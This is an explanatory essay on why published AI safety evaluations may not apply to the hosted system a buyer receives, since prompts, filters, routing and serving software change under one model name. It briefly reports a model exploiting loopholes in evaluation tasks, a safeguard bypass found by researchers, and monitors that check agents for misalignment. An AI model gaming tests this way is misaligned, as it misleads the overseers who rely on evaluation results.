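# Buying AI systems on the strength of safety evaluations when prompts, filters and routing change without a version number

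## What a buyer of a hosted AI system receives

A hosted AI system runs on somebody else's computers. The customer sends it text over a network and gets an answer back, but never holds a copy of the model. Many government agencies and companies use large language models this way, and many choose between them based partly on safety evaluations, which test whether a system helps with dangerous requests, gives harmful advice or gives in to people who try to trick it.

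An evaluation usually carries a model's name, but customers use a served system, which is the combination of the model's weights and its deployment configuration at a given moment. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The deployment configuration is everything else that shapes the answers: standing instructions, filters, rules for choosing between models, tools, reference documents, numerical settings and the software that runs it all. Much of the configuration can change while the model's name stays the same.

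An imaginary state benefits agency wants a chat assistant for residents. It buys one from an integrator, a contractor that builds products on other firms' models. The integrator uses a developer's model through a host, a cloud company that serves the model through its own interface. Before signing, the agency's procurement officer reads a published safety evaluation of the model, finds it reassuring and puts it in the file. The assistant depends on all three companies, but the agency has a contract only with the integrator.

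One real example is a virtual assistant for benefit applicants, which the Maryland Governor's Office described in November 2025 in *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*. The assistant would run on Claude, Anthropic's model family. Anthropic said it would cover food assistance (SNAP), Medicaid, temporary cash assistance and WIC, which feeds mothers and small children. The Governor's Office gave "rigorous safety testing" as one reason Claude suits sensitive government work, but named no particular test. The non-profit Code for America is building a Claude-based tool that looks up SNAP rules for caseworkers. Fox-Sowell, a reporter at StateScoop, cites Code for America's finding that US states are moving quickly from experiments to wider use.

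### From the keyboard to the answer

A resident types: "I lost some hours at work last month. Do I still qualify for food assistance?"

The integrator's application receives the question first and adds its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text. The prompt might tell the model to discuss only state programmes, write in plain English or Spanish, and never promise that someone is eligible. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts from four community collections, found that they consist mostly of operational material, such as tool protocols, formatting rules and descriptions of what the product can do, with a smaller share devoted to safety and refusals. This makes a prompt edit easy to treat as routine maintenance, even when it changes a line meant to protect residents.

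The developer or the host may add its own prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company's web and mobile apps start every conversation with one. Anthropic updates it periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which an integrator's software calls the model. An official who tries the model in the public app before buying is therefore testing a different system from the one the integrator will deliver. Even for the apps, Anthropic publishes only one version of the current prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. Instructions from different parties can also conflict. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ranks instructions from itself, developers and users in a "chain of command" and tells its models to follow the higher authority, so an instruction the integrator has never read can override one the integrator wrote.

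The request then goes through the input filter, a separate classifier or rule set that can block or redirect it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction for potentially harmful requests and outputs. A classifier can also act after the model has begun processing the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter for Claude Fable 5.1. A probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

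A vendor can sell one set of weights as two products by changing the filters. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A resident who uploads a doctor's letter about a chemical exposure might trigger one even if their question is harmless. According to the same help page, Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, 2026, first on its own apps and platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Customers using the same model could have different filters depending on which company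 hosts it.

A request that gets through reaches a router, the software that decides which model, or which copy of a model, will handle it. A router may send easy questions to a cheaper model or spread the load between data centres. It may also act on a filter's findings. Fable, for example, passes flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps notify the user and show which model answered. Through the API, the integrator has to set up the switch itself, and until it does, a blocked request returns a stop reason instead of an answer. What the integrator built therefore determines whether our resident would learn that a different model had replied. Developers have not always shown such diversions even to their direct customers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was making one of Fable 5's diversions visible after AI researchers complained.

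The model then computes its output from its weights, which are numbers that a host can store in more or fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory they need and rounds them, which engineers call quantization. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report on a model with public weights, gives the released format as 16-bit and mentions a planned 8-bit version. It also advises anyone who deploys the model to log the quantization along with the model version, the chat template and the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each next word. Any host can quantize public weights itself. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a host may serve a quantized or otherwise modified model, or even a substitute, while claiming that it is equivalent to another deployment. They add that the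 host may have no malicious intent.

The weights do not contain this month's income limit, so the assistant has to look it up. In retrieval, software searches the agency's policy manual and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, often before the model starts. Tools let the model act as it works, for example by running a benefits calculator or querying the case-management system. When agency staff replace a chapter of the manual, they also change the served system, probably without thinking of it that way.

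Last, the draft answer goes through an output filter. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) examines where to place filters and what happens when software rewrites a response so that it can pass. Making an answer more general can prevent a useful reply from being blocked, but the paper warns that in high-stakes fields the rewriting must not remove support that a person needs for their safety. If this step removed the crisis-line number from a benefits assistant's answer, the system would have failed even though the model's draft was right.

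The usual division of control in a chain like the agency's is roughly as follows, though a contract can alter it.

| Layer | Who can change it | Would the agency see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator's prompt | Integrator, sometimes at the agency's request | Only if the integrator shares the text |
| Provider's system prompt | Developer or host | Seldom |
| Input and output filters | Developer or host; integrator for any it adds | Sometimes through a notice, otherwise as odd refusals |
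| Router | Developer, host or integrator | Only if the answer carries a model label and the integrator passes it on |
| Weights | Developer; with public weights, also host or integrator | Often through a new model name, but not reliably |
| Numerical precision and serving software | Developer or host | Hardly ever |
| Decoding settings | Integrator, within the host's limits | Only if the integrator reports it |
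| Tools and retrieval | Integrator and agency | Yes for the agency's own documents |

The agency could ask the integrator about several of these rows, but the integrator has no answer for the others. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose after release, did not try to measure the content of system prompts or the choice of route, because outsiders cannot inspect the prompts and providers do not report the routes.

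### Why the agency relied on somebody else's test

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI system by someone other than its developer or seller, such as a research organisation, specialist firm or government body. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, says developers can use these evaluations to check their own tests, study the same question with different methods, and get expertise they lack, for instance in biosecurity.

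Evaluators often get more access than ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from before its release, and in some cases access to the model's written reasoning. Testers in cybersecurity and biology worked on models both with and without safety mitigations, since a filter that blocks every dangerous question would prevent them from measuring the model's knowledge. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers them payment that never depends on the result, which removes one obvious concern about bias. It also reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy, which is still a concern because buyers see only the reports it approved.

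Most of this testing is done quickly, shortly before release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the research group METR 10 business days of API access with visible reasoning. METR ran a small number of its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR was assessing how far the model could automate AI research, a very different use from food assistance. Anthropic ran most of the system card's other evaluations itself. Some outside testing also happens after release. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards of Fable 5 around the time in June 2026 when the company retrained a classifier for the model, which it had already launched.

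The agency can do some of the testing itself, and is better placed than anyone to do that part. Its caseworkers know the income limits and can write two hundred questions with known answers. They cannot easily find out whether a determined attacker could get the assistant to help with malware, or whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Few organisations can do that work rigorously, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and experts who combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field are scarce. Even repeating a developer's tests in full takes a great deal of time and computing power, and an ordinary customer would not get access to the model without its mitigations. For these risks, a state agency has little choice but to rely on someone else's results.

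An agency can rely on someone else's evaluation only if it tested the system the agency is buying. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report the model, reasoning setting, tool access, safeguards and harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let a model carry out a task). The integrator wrote much of the agency's harness after the evaluation had finished, so the evaluation did not cover that part.

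### How packaged software differs

Buyers of packaged software have relied on other people's test results for decades, which works because the software can be identified exactly. A program that a customer installs is a fixed set of files with a version number. Anyone can also compute a file's hash, a short string that changes if any bit of the file changes. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how security work relies on these identifiers. An entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists the affected versions, and an audit of a device's firmware gives the hash of the file audited. A later reader can then check whether a finding is about the program they have, although the identifiers don't make that program secure.

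Engineers had to build that reliability, partly in response to failures. In 2016 someone removed a small package called left-pad from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Thousands of other programs could no longer be built, which showed that a name alone was a poor reference. Projects now commonly use lockfiles, which record the exact version of every component, and check the hash of each download.

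Formal certification is stricter still. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, a certificate covers only the versions and configurations that its paperwork specifies. According to the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a product that moves from v1.0 to v1.0.1 is no longer covered by its certificate, and the vendor can use a process called Assurance Continuity to deal with the change. A draft of the underlying ISO/IEC standard also advises purchasers to look at which properties the evaluators examined, and how, before deciding whether a certificate is useful to them. Tying certificates to versions lets buyers check whether theirs is covered by reading the version number on their own machine, though it can seem pedantic when an update only fixes a spelling mistake.

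The agency receives no file that it could hash to check whether the system has changed. This matters because it chose the service partly on the strength of a test of a particular configuration. Ordinary web services such as webmail also change, but their customers don't expect version numbers.

Suppose the assistant launched in June 2026 and it is now December. The invoice shows the same model name, but the integrator has reworded its prompt after some complaints, the developer has retrained a filter, the host has moved to new serving software and the agency has replaced a chapter of its manual. Nobody was careless, and some of the changes may have made the assistant safer. Whether anyone had to tell the agency depends on its contract, and whether it could find out for itself depends on which layers have version numbers. The evaluation in the procurement file predates these changes, so it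 may no longer describe the assistant the agency is using.

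## What an evaluation result refers to

A buyer who relies on a published safety test has to accept both that some configuration passed the test and that the system now running under the same name is that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call these the substantive and referential parts of a safety claim.

A flaw in the test undermines the substantive part. OpenAI describes a case in which METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could finish tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after reviewers found that the model had exploited loopholes in some of the tasks. A retrained filter can undermine the referential part even though everything in the test report remains true.

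Outsiders have a hard time telling the two failures apart. Suppose a university group repeats a published test on the benefits agency's model and finds that the model refuses far fewer dangerous requests than the report stated. The original testers may have made a mistake, the group may have used a slightly different method, or the provider may have changed something in between. Without a version number to compare, the group can't tell which happened and learns very little from the failed replication.

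### Names, configurations and contexts

Ristea and Mavroudis make this precise with three definitions. Take a set *I* of identifiers, such as model names, and a set *S* of the configurations that matter for some class of safety claims. A resolution is a mapping

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

The mapping takes a name and returns the configuration that name refers to, or ⊥ if there is none. For a hosted model, the provider's servers repeat the mapping for every request, and the customer sees only the answer.

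A configuration here means every part of the served system, including the weights, that could materially affect the behaviour under test. Whether a change creates a new configuration therefore depends on the claim. For example, a new chapter in the agency's policy manual probably doesn't matter to a claim about malware, but it matters a great deal to a claim about whether the assistant gets income limits right.

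The same name can lead to different places depending on who asks, when and from where. Ristea and Mavroudis write r(i; c) for the configuration that identifier *i* leads to in circumstances *c*, and call a range of such circumstances a context, *C*. A context might be a year, a region, a group of users or some combination. Then

stable(r, i, C) holds when r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C.

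A model name might refer to the same system for a week but not for a year, or in the United States but not in Europe. Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, has identifiers that differ in how firmly they are fixed. A branch name moves along with the latest work. A tag marks a release and stays in place only because people agree not to move it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it can't refer to anything else. A model alias behaves like a branch name, and a snapshot name is at best like a tag, since it stays fixed only if the provider keeps a promise not to change the system behind it.

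The last definition connects names to claims. A safety claim about the system called *i*, for use in context *C*, is bound when

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥

and otherwise it is unbound. The condition about ⊥ is there because a name can lead reliably to nothing. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users on June 12, 2026, after the US government applied export controls to it, and restored it on July 1. During those weeks the name was perfectly stable and no use to anyone.

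Whether a certificate is bound depends on the context chosen. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a certificate as bound when an auditor issues it and unbound once the system has changed. By their own definition, it would be tidier to say that the certificate was always bound for the period before the change and never bound for the longer period that includes it. Buyers care about the longer period. If our agency signs a three-year contract, its context is three years of requests from one state's residents, through one host and one integrator. A test run on one week in May covers very little of that.

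A claim can also be bound without anyone outside the provider being able to tell. The provider may have changed nothing for a year, but the customer sees only outputs, any metadata that comes with them, and public documentation. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore say, in explaining their definition, that a later party needs a procedure for recovering the configuration, which their formula does not require. They propose attestation and behavioural fingerprinting for this purpose.

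### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms, the case against relying on a test result alone is short:

1. The test covered one configuration.
2. The buyer gets whatever configuration the name leads to now.
3. Nobody can tell from the name whether the two match.
4. So the result alone does not justify relying on the system the buyer gets.

An evaluation result may not refer to any configuration that customers use. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the two as configurations of one model and says it will note which of them each evaluation used. Some tests used neither. For chemical and biological risks, expert red-teamers, who try to draw out harmful behaviour, worked with an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had prepared without its training to avoid harm. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare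 this version with the final Mythos 5 but expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, but part of the evidence still comes from weights that no customer uses.

Results can also be labelled with the wrong model. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that said "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The company also ran Fable in a mode that blocks flagged requests for a chart in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, whereas its apps pass those requests to an older model. Readers can find these discrepancies because Anthropic records such details more carefully than most.

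The claim that buyers get whatever configuration the product name currently points to is harder to dispute. The main exception is a buyer who downloads public weights and runs them on its own computers, since nobody else can alter that system. A snapshot is a partial exception, because it fixes the weights but the provider can still change the rest of the configuration. The claim is also too simple, because providers sometimes release a change to a fraction of users first or run two versions at once to compare them. Two residents who type the same question in the same minute may therefore reach different configurations.

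Most of the argument depends on the claim that the name doesn't reveal a mismatch. Fable 5 supports this claim well, since it had at least four configurations under one name in about two months. Anthropic launched the model on June 9. By June 11 it had replaced a safeguard against using Fable to develop competing frontier models, and it removed a system card footnote about the model's alignment under the old safeguard because the footnote no longer applied. On July 1 the model returned from its suspension with a retrained cybersecurity classifier. In early August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. By then flagged biology requests were going to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which had received them at launch.

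Anthropic announced these changes on its blog, so a customer who followed it could have kept up with whatever the company chose to announce. The customer could not have learned of the changes from the name. Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's own label for its serving set-up kept changing even under dated snapshot names.

The argument also has a gap, because a mismatch matters only if it could affect the property that the evaluators tested. Ristea and Mavroudis address this by defining a name as unstable only when it leads to "more than one materially different configuration". Without some such limit, replacing a server would invalidate every evaluation. But somebody still has to decide whether a given change is material, and the direct way to find out is to run the test again.

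The published result may be adequate if the agency also has good evidence that nothing relevant has changed since the evaluation, but the agency has only the result on file. The served system may still be safe, and the result may still be accurate for it.

### Objections

One reply is that most changes are improvements. Providers retrain filters to replace worse ones, so an old test should, if anything, understate how safe the system is now.

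Anthropic considered both of Fable's classifier updates improvements, but the first made the system stricter and the second made it more permissive. According to Anthropic, the cybersecurity classifier it introduced on July 1 stops one reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August update, in which the company rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, retrained it, and cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85%.

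A June test of how often Fable answers ordinary health questions would have been much too pessimistic by late August, while a test of how often it blocks dangerous biology might still be about right. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content but gave no figure, and a buyer can't work one out from the fact that the update was an improvement. The developer's competence and good intentions are evidence about the developer, which the buyer could have had without reading any evaluation.

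Small changes to a system often leave evaluation results roughly valid. If the integrator rewords the assistant's greeting, it would be odd to discard a study of bioweapons risk. But a small edit can have a large effect, and the same edit can affect different models differently.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models with four sets of surrounding instructions, ranging from an ordinary chatbot setup to an explicit request to help users check the answers. Trained coders scored 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced each one. The most elaborate instructions raised one model to the top of the scale for helping users verify its output but had no measurable effect on another. A prompt edit that proves harmless in testing could therefore have a large effect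 after the provider replaces the model's weights, and the reverse could also happen.

A buyer can leave a margin between the measured rate and the highest rate it will accept. If the agency can tolerate 10 successful harmful requests in 100, a rise from 2 to 6 doesn't change its decision, but it would if the limit were 3. A claim such as "below 10%" will usually stay true longer than a claim such as "2%", and it may be precise enough for purchasing.

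The best reply is that evaluators can test the whole product. Vishwarupe and colleagues provide much of the case for doing so. They imagine two hospital tools built on identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The tools behave very differently, and no test of the weights alone could reveal it. In their notation, behaviour is a function of three things:

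behaviour = f(weights, scaffolding, setting)

Scaffolding covers the prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and user interface. The setting is the users, the task and the people who supervise. Anyone who tests only the weights has to assume that the scaffolding and setting are fixed or irrelevant.

A team that audited 16 benchmarks concludes that researchers should tie each claim about alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend) to the level at which they gathered the evidence: the model, single responses, whole conversations, or the deployed system in its workplace. Most current evidence comes from single responses. Evaluators could test whole products, but the standard benchmarks mostly don't. None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, though a caseworker using a benefits assistant would presumably want that help.

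Even where they do, the objection has limits. Nobody can test the agency's assistant before the integrator has built it. Testing with the filters on may hide what the weights could do if the filters failed. A test that is closer to what the buyer will use is also likely to go out of date sooner. Even a test of the whole product is guaranteed to match it only on the day of the test, because any layer can change afterwards.

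### Which changes void which results

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators separates claims about what a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A buyer who wants to know when a result stops applying needs a slightly different division, because a finished product's behaviour depends on all its layers together. A change voids a result if it leaves the result unsupported for the current system, though the result may still be true.

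| What the evaluators measured | What it tells a buyer | Changes that void it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling, with safeguards removed | The worst the weights could do if everything else failed | New weights; better tools; more computing per task |
| Strength of the safeguards | How often dangerous requests get through | Any change to the filters; usually new weights as well |
| Behaviour of the full product | What users actually meet | A relevant change to any layer |

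A capability ceiling remains valid when the filters change, because the testers removed them. It may not hold for new weights, and better tools can raise it even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the "ceiling" was a lower bound, and OpenAI says that reports should describe such results as lower bounds.

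A buyer's most durable reassurance is a finding that the weights lack a dangerous ability even when testers try hard to elicit it, because a filter failure can't release an ability the model doesn't have. Such findings are getting harder to obtain at the frontier. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons, and it relies on classifiers, access controls and other protections to keep the risk low. In such cases, more of the safety case depends on measurements of safeguards, which go out of date sooner.

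The safety results published at Fable 5's launch soon went out of date. In the launch post, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had tried harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that Fable had complied with none. An external bug bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Three days later the government restricted the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic considers the bypass minor, since weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, but it retrained the classifier anyway. The launch results describe the old classifier, which Fable stopped using when it came back on July 1. They had begun to go out of date even before the system changed, because people had kept looking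 for new attacks.

The system card has an example of full-product behaviour that bears directly on a benefits assistant. Anthropic found that the June model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed the problem in its own app, claude.ai, by updating the system prompt, but those updates don't reach the API, which the agency's integrator uses. An evaluator who tested the app would have seen mostly good answers. The agency would have had the same weights without the corrective prompt, unless the integrator happened to write something equivalent, so the app result would not have applied to the agency even before anybody changed anything.

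### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests, and a filter stops 95% of the harmful answers. Out of 100 such requests, 40 produce a harmful answer, the filter stops 38 of them, and 2 reach the user. Then the provider retrains the filter so that it bothers fewer innocent people, and it now stops only 85%. It catches 34 of the 40, and 6 get through. As a formula:

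share getting through = compliance rate × (1 − share the filter stops)

0.40 × 0.05 = 2%, and 0.40 × 0.15 = 6%

The weights are identical and the name is the same, but three times as many harmful answers get through. (The numbers are invented, though a filter that gets looser to reduce complaints is not far-fetched.)

Another model might comply with only 2% of harmful requests without any filter. A test of the finished product would give both models the same 2%. A buyer would have no way of telling which result depends heavily on a filter that somebody may retrain next month.

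This is a good reason to want figures from both before and after safeguards are applied, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They argue that a model may look safe only because it isn't yet very capable, in which case its safeguards have never been seriously tested. Strong results with safeguards on don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. At the time, most of the companies they looked at reported only one of the two sets of figures.

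The four models in their case study are now well out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they used a test of chemistry knowledge as a stand-in, with questions mild enough not to trigger filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on knowledge, 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on knowledge. o1 therefore looks like GPT-4o on knowledge alone and like Gemini on compliance alone, although it could reveal much more than Gemini if its safeguards failed.

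Having both figures still doesn't settle how much gets through. The multiplication above is exact only if the 95% comes from testing the filter on this model's own answers. If the filter was tested on a separate collection of harmful texts, the calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, meaning that the filter is no more likely to miss an answer the model would give than one it would refuse to give. That assumption may not hold, because a cleverly disguised request may well get past both the model and the filter.

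Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests, 90 plainly worded and 10 disguised. With its refusals switched off, the model answers all 100, and the filter catches every plain case and 5 of the disguised ones, or 95% in total. With refusals back on, the model refuses 60 plain requests and answers the other 40, including all 10 disguised ones. The filter misses the same 5, so 5% get through, rather than the 2% a buyer would get by multiplying 40% compliance by the filter's 5% miss rate. Both published figures are still correct. If the model had refused the 5 requests that the filter misses, nothing would have got through. A buyer who knows only that the model complies with 40% of requests and the filter stops 95% can therefore conclude only that between 0 and 5% get through. With a filter that stops 85%, the range is 0 to 15%. To narrow the range, someone has to test the model and the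 filter together, and repeat the test when either changes.

### One model under two names

Anthropic built Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same weights but with different safeguards, which makes it awkward to file evaluations by model name. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of their system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, refers to Mythos by default and mentions Fable where the difference in safeguards matters. This convention is sensible for a reader who wants to know what the model can do, but a procurement officer buying Fable would have to check whether each finding carries over.

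Results about the limits of capability carry over best. If testers tried hard to get Mythos to do something and failed, Fable probably can't do it either. Results about the biology and cybersecurity safeguards don't carry over, because those safeguards are the difference between the two products.

Ordinary behaviour mostly carries over from Mythos to Fable. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it found that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover to another model, and it described performance in those sessions as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. Questions about food assistance would nearly all fall in that group. The remaining sessions involve a fallback model with different weights. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared Anthropic's results for the two versions of the September model, 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on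 Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. If that is right, a safety evaluation of Fable's weights alone would have missed all of those attacks.

The same name can also refer to different configurations for different users. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to give its cybersecurity partners a Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but not the cybersecurity ones. One passage of the launch post calls the biologists' version Fable 5 with safeguards removed, and another calls it Mythos 5.

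Still, selling the two products under separate names is better than using one name, because a buyer can see which broad level of safeguards a report covers, though not which version of the filters. An officer who files a November test of Mythos 5.2 as evidence about Fable 5.2 has a good record of what the weights can do but almost no information about the filters residents will encounter.

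## Which layers carry a version and which do not

The names Fable and Mythos don't show which version of the filters is running. The weights are easier to identify, and other layers fall in between. An identifier only helps if the buyer can see it and the provider doesn't change what it refers to. A build number in a developer's private database doesn't help the benefits agency, nor does a public name that the developer may later point at something else.

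### Weights

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one fixed set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and an updated version gets a new ID. Before the 4.6 generation, a full ID included a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Anthropic then dropped the dates, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it has the same format as the older alias. Anthropic calls it a "common misconception" that the new short names switch to newer snapshots, but the mistake seems understandable for readers who learned the old system.

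OpenAI's model names need similar care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but it lists only one name, gpt-6-astra, which has no date. Another undated name, gpt-5.6, is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A third, chat-latest, follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released or updated it five times between May and October 2026, and recommends other models for production use. The changelog also calls chat-latest a "snapshot", though the same entries say OpenAI will regularly update the model underneath.

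Google's cloud documentation, which Abraham and Bucknall quote, describes an "auto-updated alias" that always points to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. That wording, at least, makes clear that the model behind the alias will change.

OpenAI's description of snapshots covers behaviour as well as weights, so it is harder to meet. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. According to its *Changelog*, on September 25 the company fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Both names stayed the same. If the agency had tested whether GPT-6 Sol could read photographs of payslips on September 23, its results would have been out of date two days later.

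OpenAI announced this update, naming the models and the date, and told customers what to do about it. When it made a similar repair to GPT-5.4 in March, OpenAI said that some image tasks might improve and that customers didn't need to do anything. That advice is reasonable for customers who want the product to work, but less so for those relying on a report of tests run before the repair.

Even a model name that always refers to the same snapshot is eventually retired. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice on its *Deprecations* page that it would remove a group of older audio models and snapshots. A three-year contract may well outlast the snapshot the agency tested before signing.

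### Prompts and policies

On January 22, 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the date and describe the new tone as more conversational, but include neither the prompt's text nor a version number. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its app, so customers can save a copy and compare it with later versions, but our agency's assistant doesn't use that prompt.

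OpenAI keeps a better public history of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The release notes give dates and summaries for four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. But publishing a new rule doesn't by itself change a model that OpenAI has already trained.

The integrator's own prompt could have the best version history of any layer, because it is text that the integrator can keep in Git. Until recently, the integrator could also store it with OpenAI as a reusable prompt object. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was deprecating those objects, so integrators who relied on them will have to keep the history elsewhere.

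Usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a service, are also part of the record. Testers need a standard for deciding which answers count as unsafe, and the provider's policy is an obvious choice. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that ties its policy to a particular model version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have policies that cover the whole service, so someone reading an old evaluation can't tell which revision applied to the system tested. This is probably the least worrying gap, because the policies are public and anyone can archive them with a date.

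### Filters

The version of a filter is harder to identify than the version of a model's weights, and how hard depends on whether the customer buys the filter separately or gets it built into the service.

OpenAI offers a separate moderation model, usually called omni-moderation-latest, that scores text and images for categories such as harassment and self-harm. OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. If the integrator blocks any answer that scores above 0.7 for self-harm, an upgrade might move the same supportive answer to a distressed resident from 0.6 to 0.8, and the assistant would start blocking it although the integrator had changed nothing. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* refers to a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, but the code examples in OpenAI's current guide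 use the "latest" name, so an integrator who copies them gets a version that can change.

Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has the most developed versioning of the three large filter products considered here. It lets customers add their own filters on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosting models from many developers. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* explains that a customer creates a numbered version by taking a snapshot of the guardrail. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* reference lists the version as a required field, so the application has to supply either a number or the word DRAFT. An integrator could log that number with every answer and later know which guardrail settings were used.

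The version number covers the customer's settings, but AWS also maintains the detectors that apply them. AWS upgraded several filters in its Standard tier on November 19, 2025, "without requiring changes to existing configurations", according to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. One result, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025), was that the content filters could now catch harmful text in code comments and variable names. A customer that called guardrail 3 on November 18 and again on November 20 would apparently have had the same settings but a different filter.

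AWS gives customers some control over this. The upgrade applied to the Standard tier, and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* presents choosing a tier as a way to decide when to adopt new capabilities. *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also mentions guardrail profiles for "controlling model versioning and future upgrades". Customers may therefore be able to keep the detectors unchanged, but a guardrail's version number alone doesn't show whether they have done so.

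Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default. Customers cannot tell anything about the filter from the name of the model they call.

Built-in filters carry even less version information. Anthropic says its safety classifiers, request router and sampling logic, which governs how the model picks words, can all change while a model ID stays the same. On the same page, it says it doesn't update the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID, so "configuration" must mean something much narrower than everything that shapes the answers. Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor, which is probably fair for most customers, though a health department might not have considered the August update to Fable's biology classifier minor.

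When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it added another safeguard, a monitor that checks an agent's work for signs of misalignment in some requests and can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI gave the monitor no separate version. An evaluator who tests Astra as an agent would need to record whether the monitor was active, and could identify it only by date.

### Routing, settings and serving software

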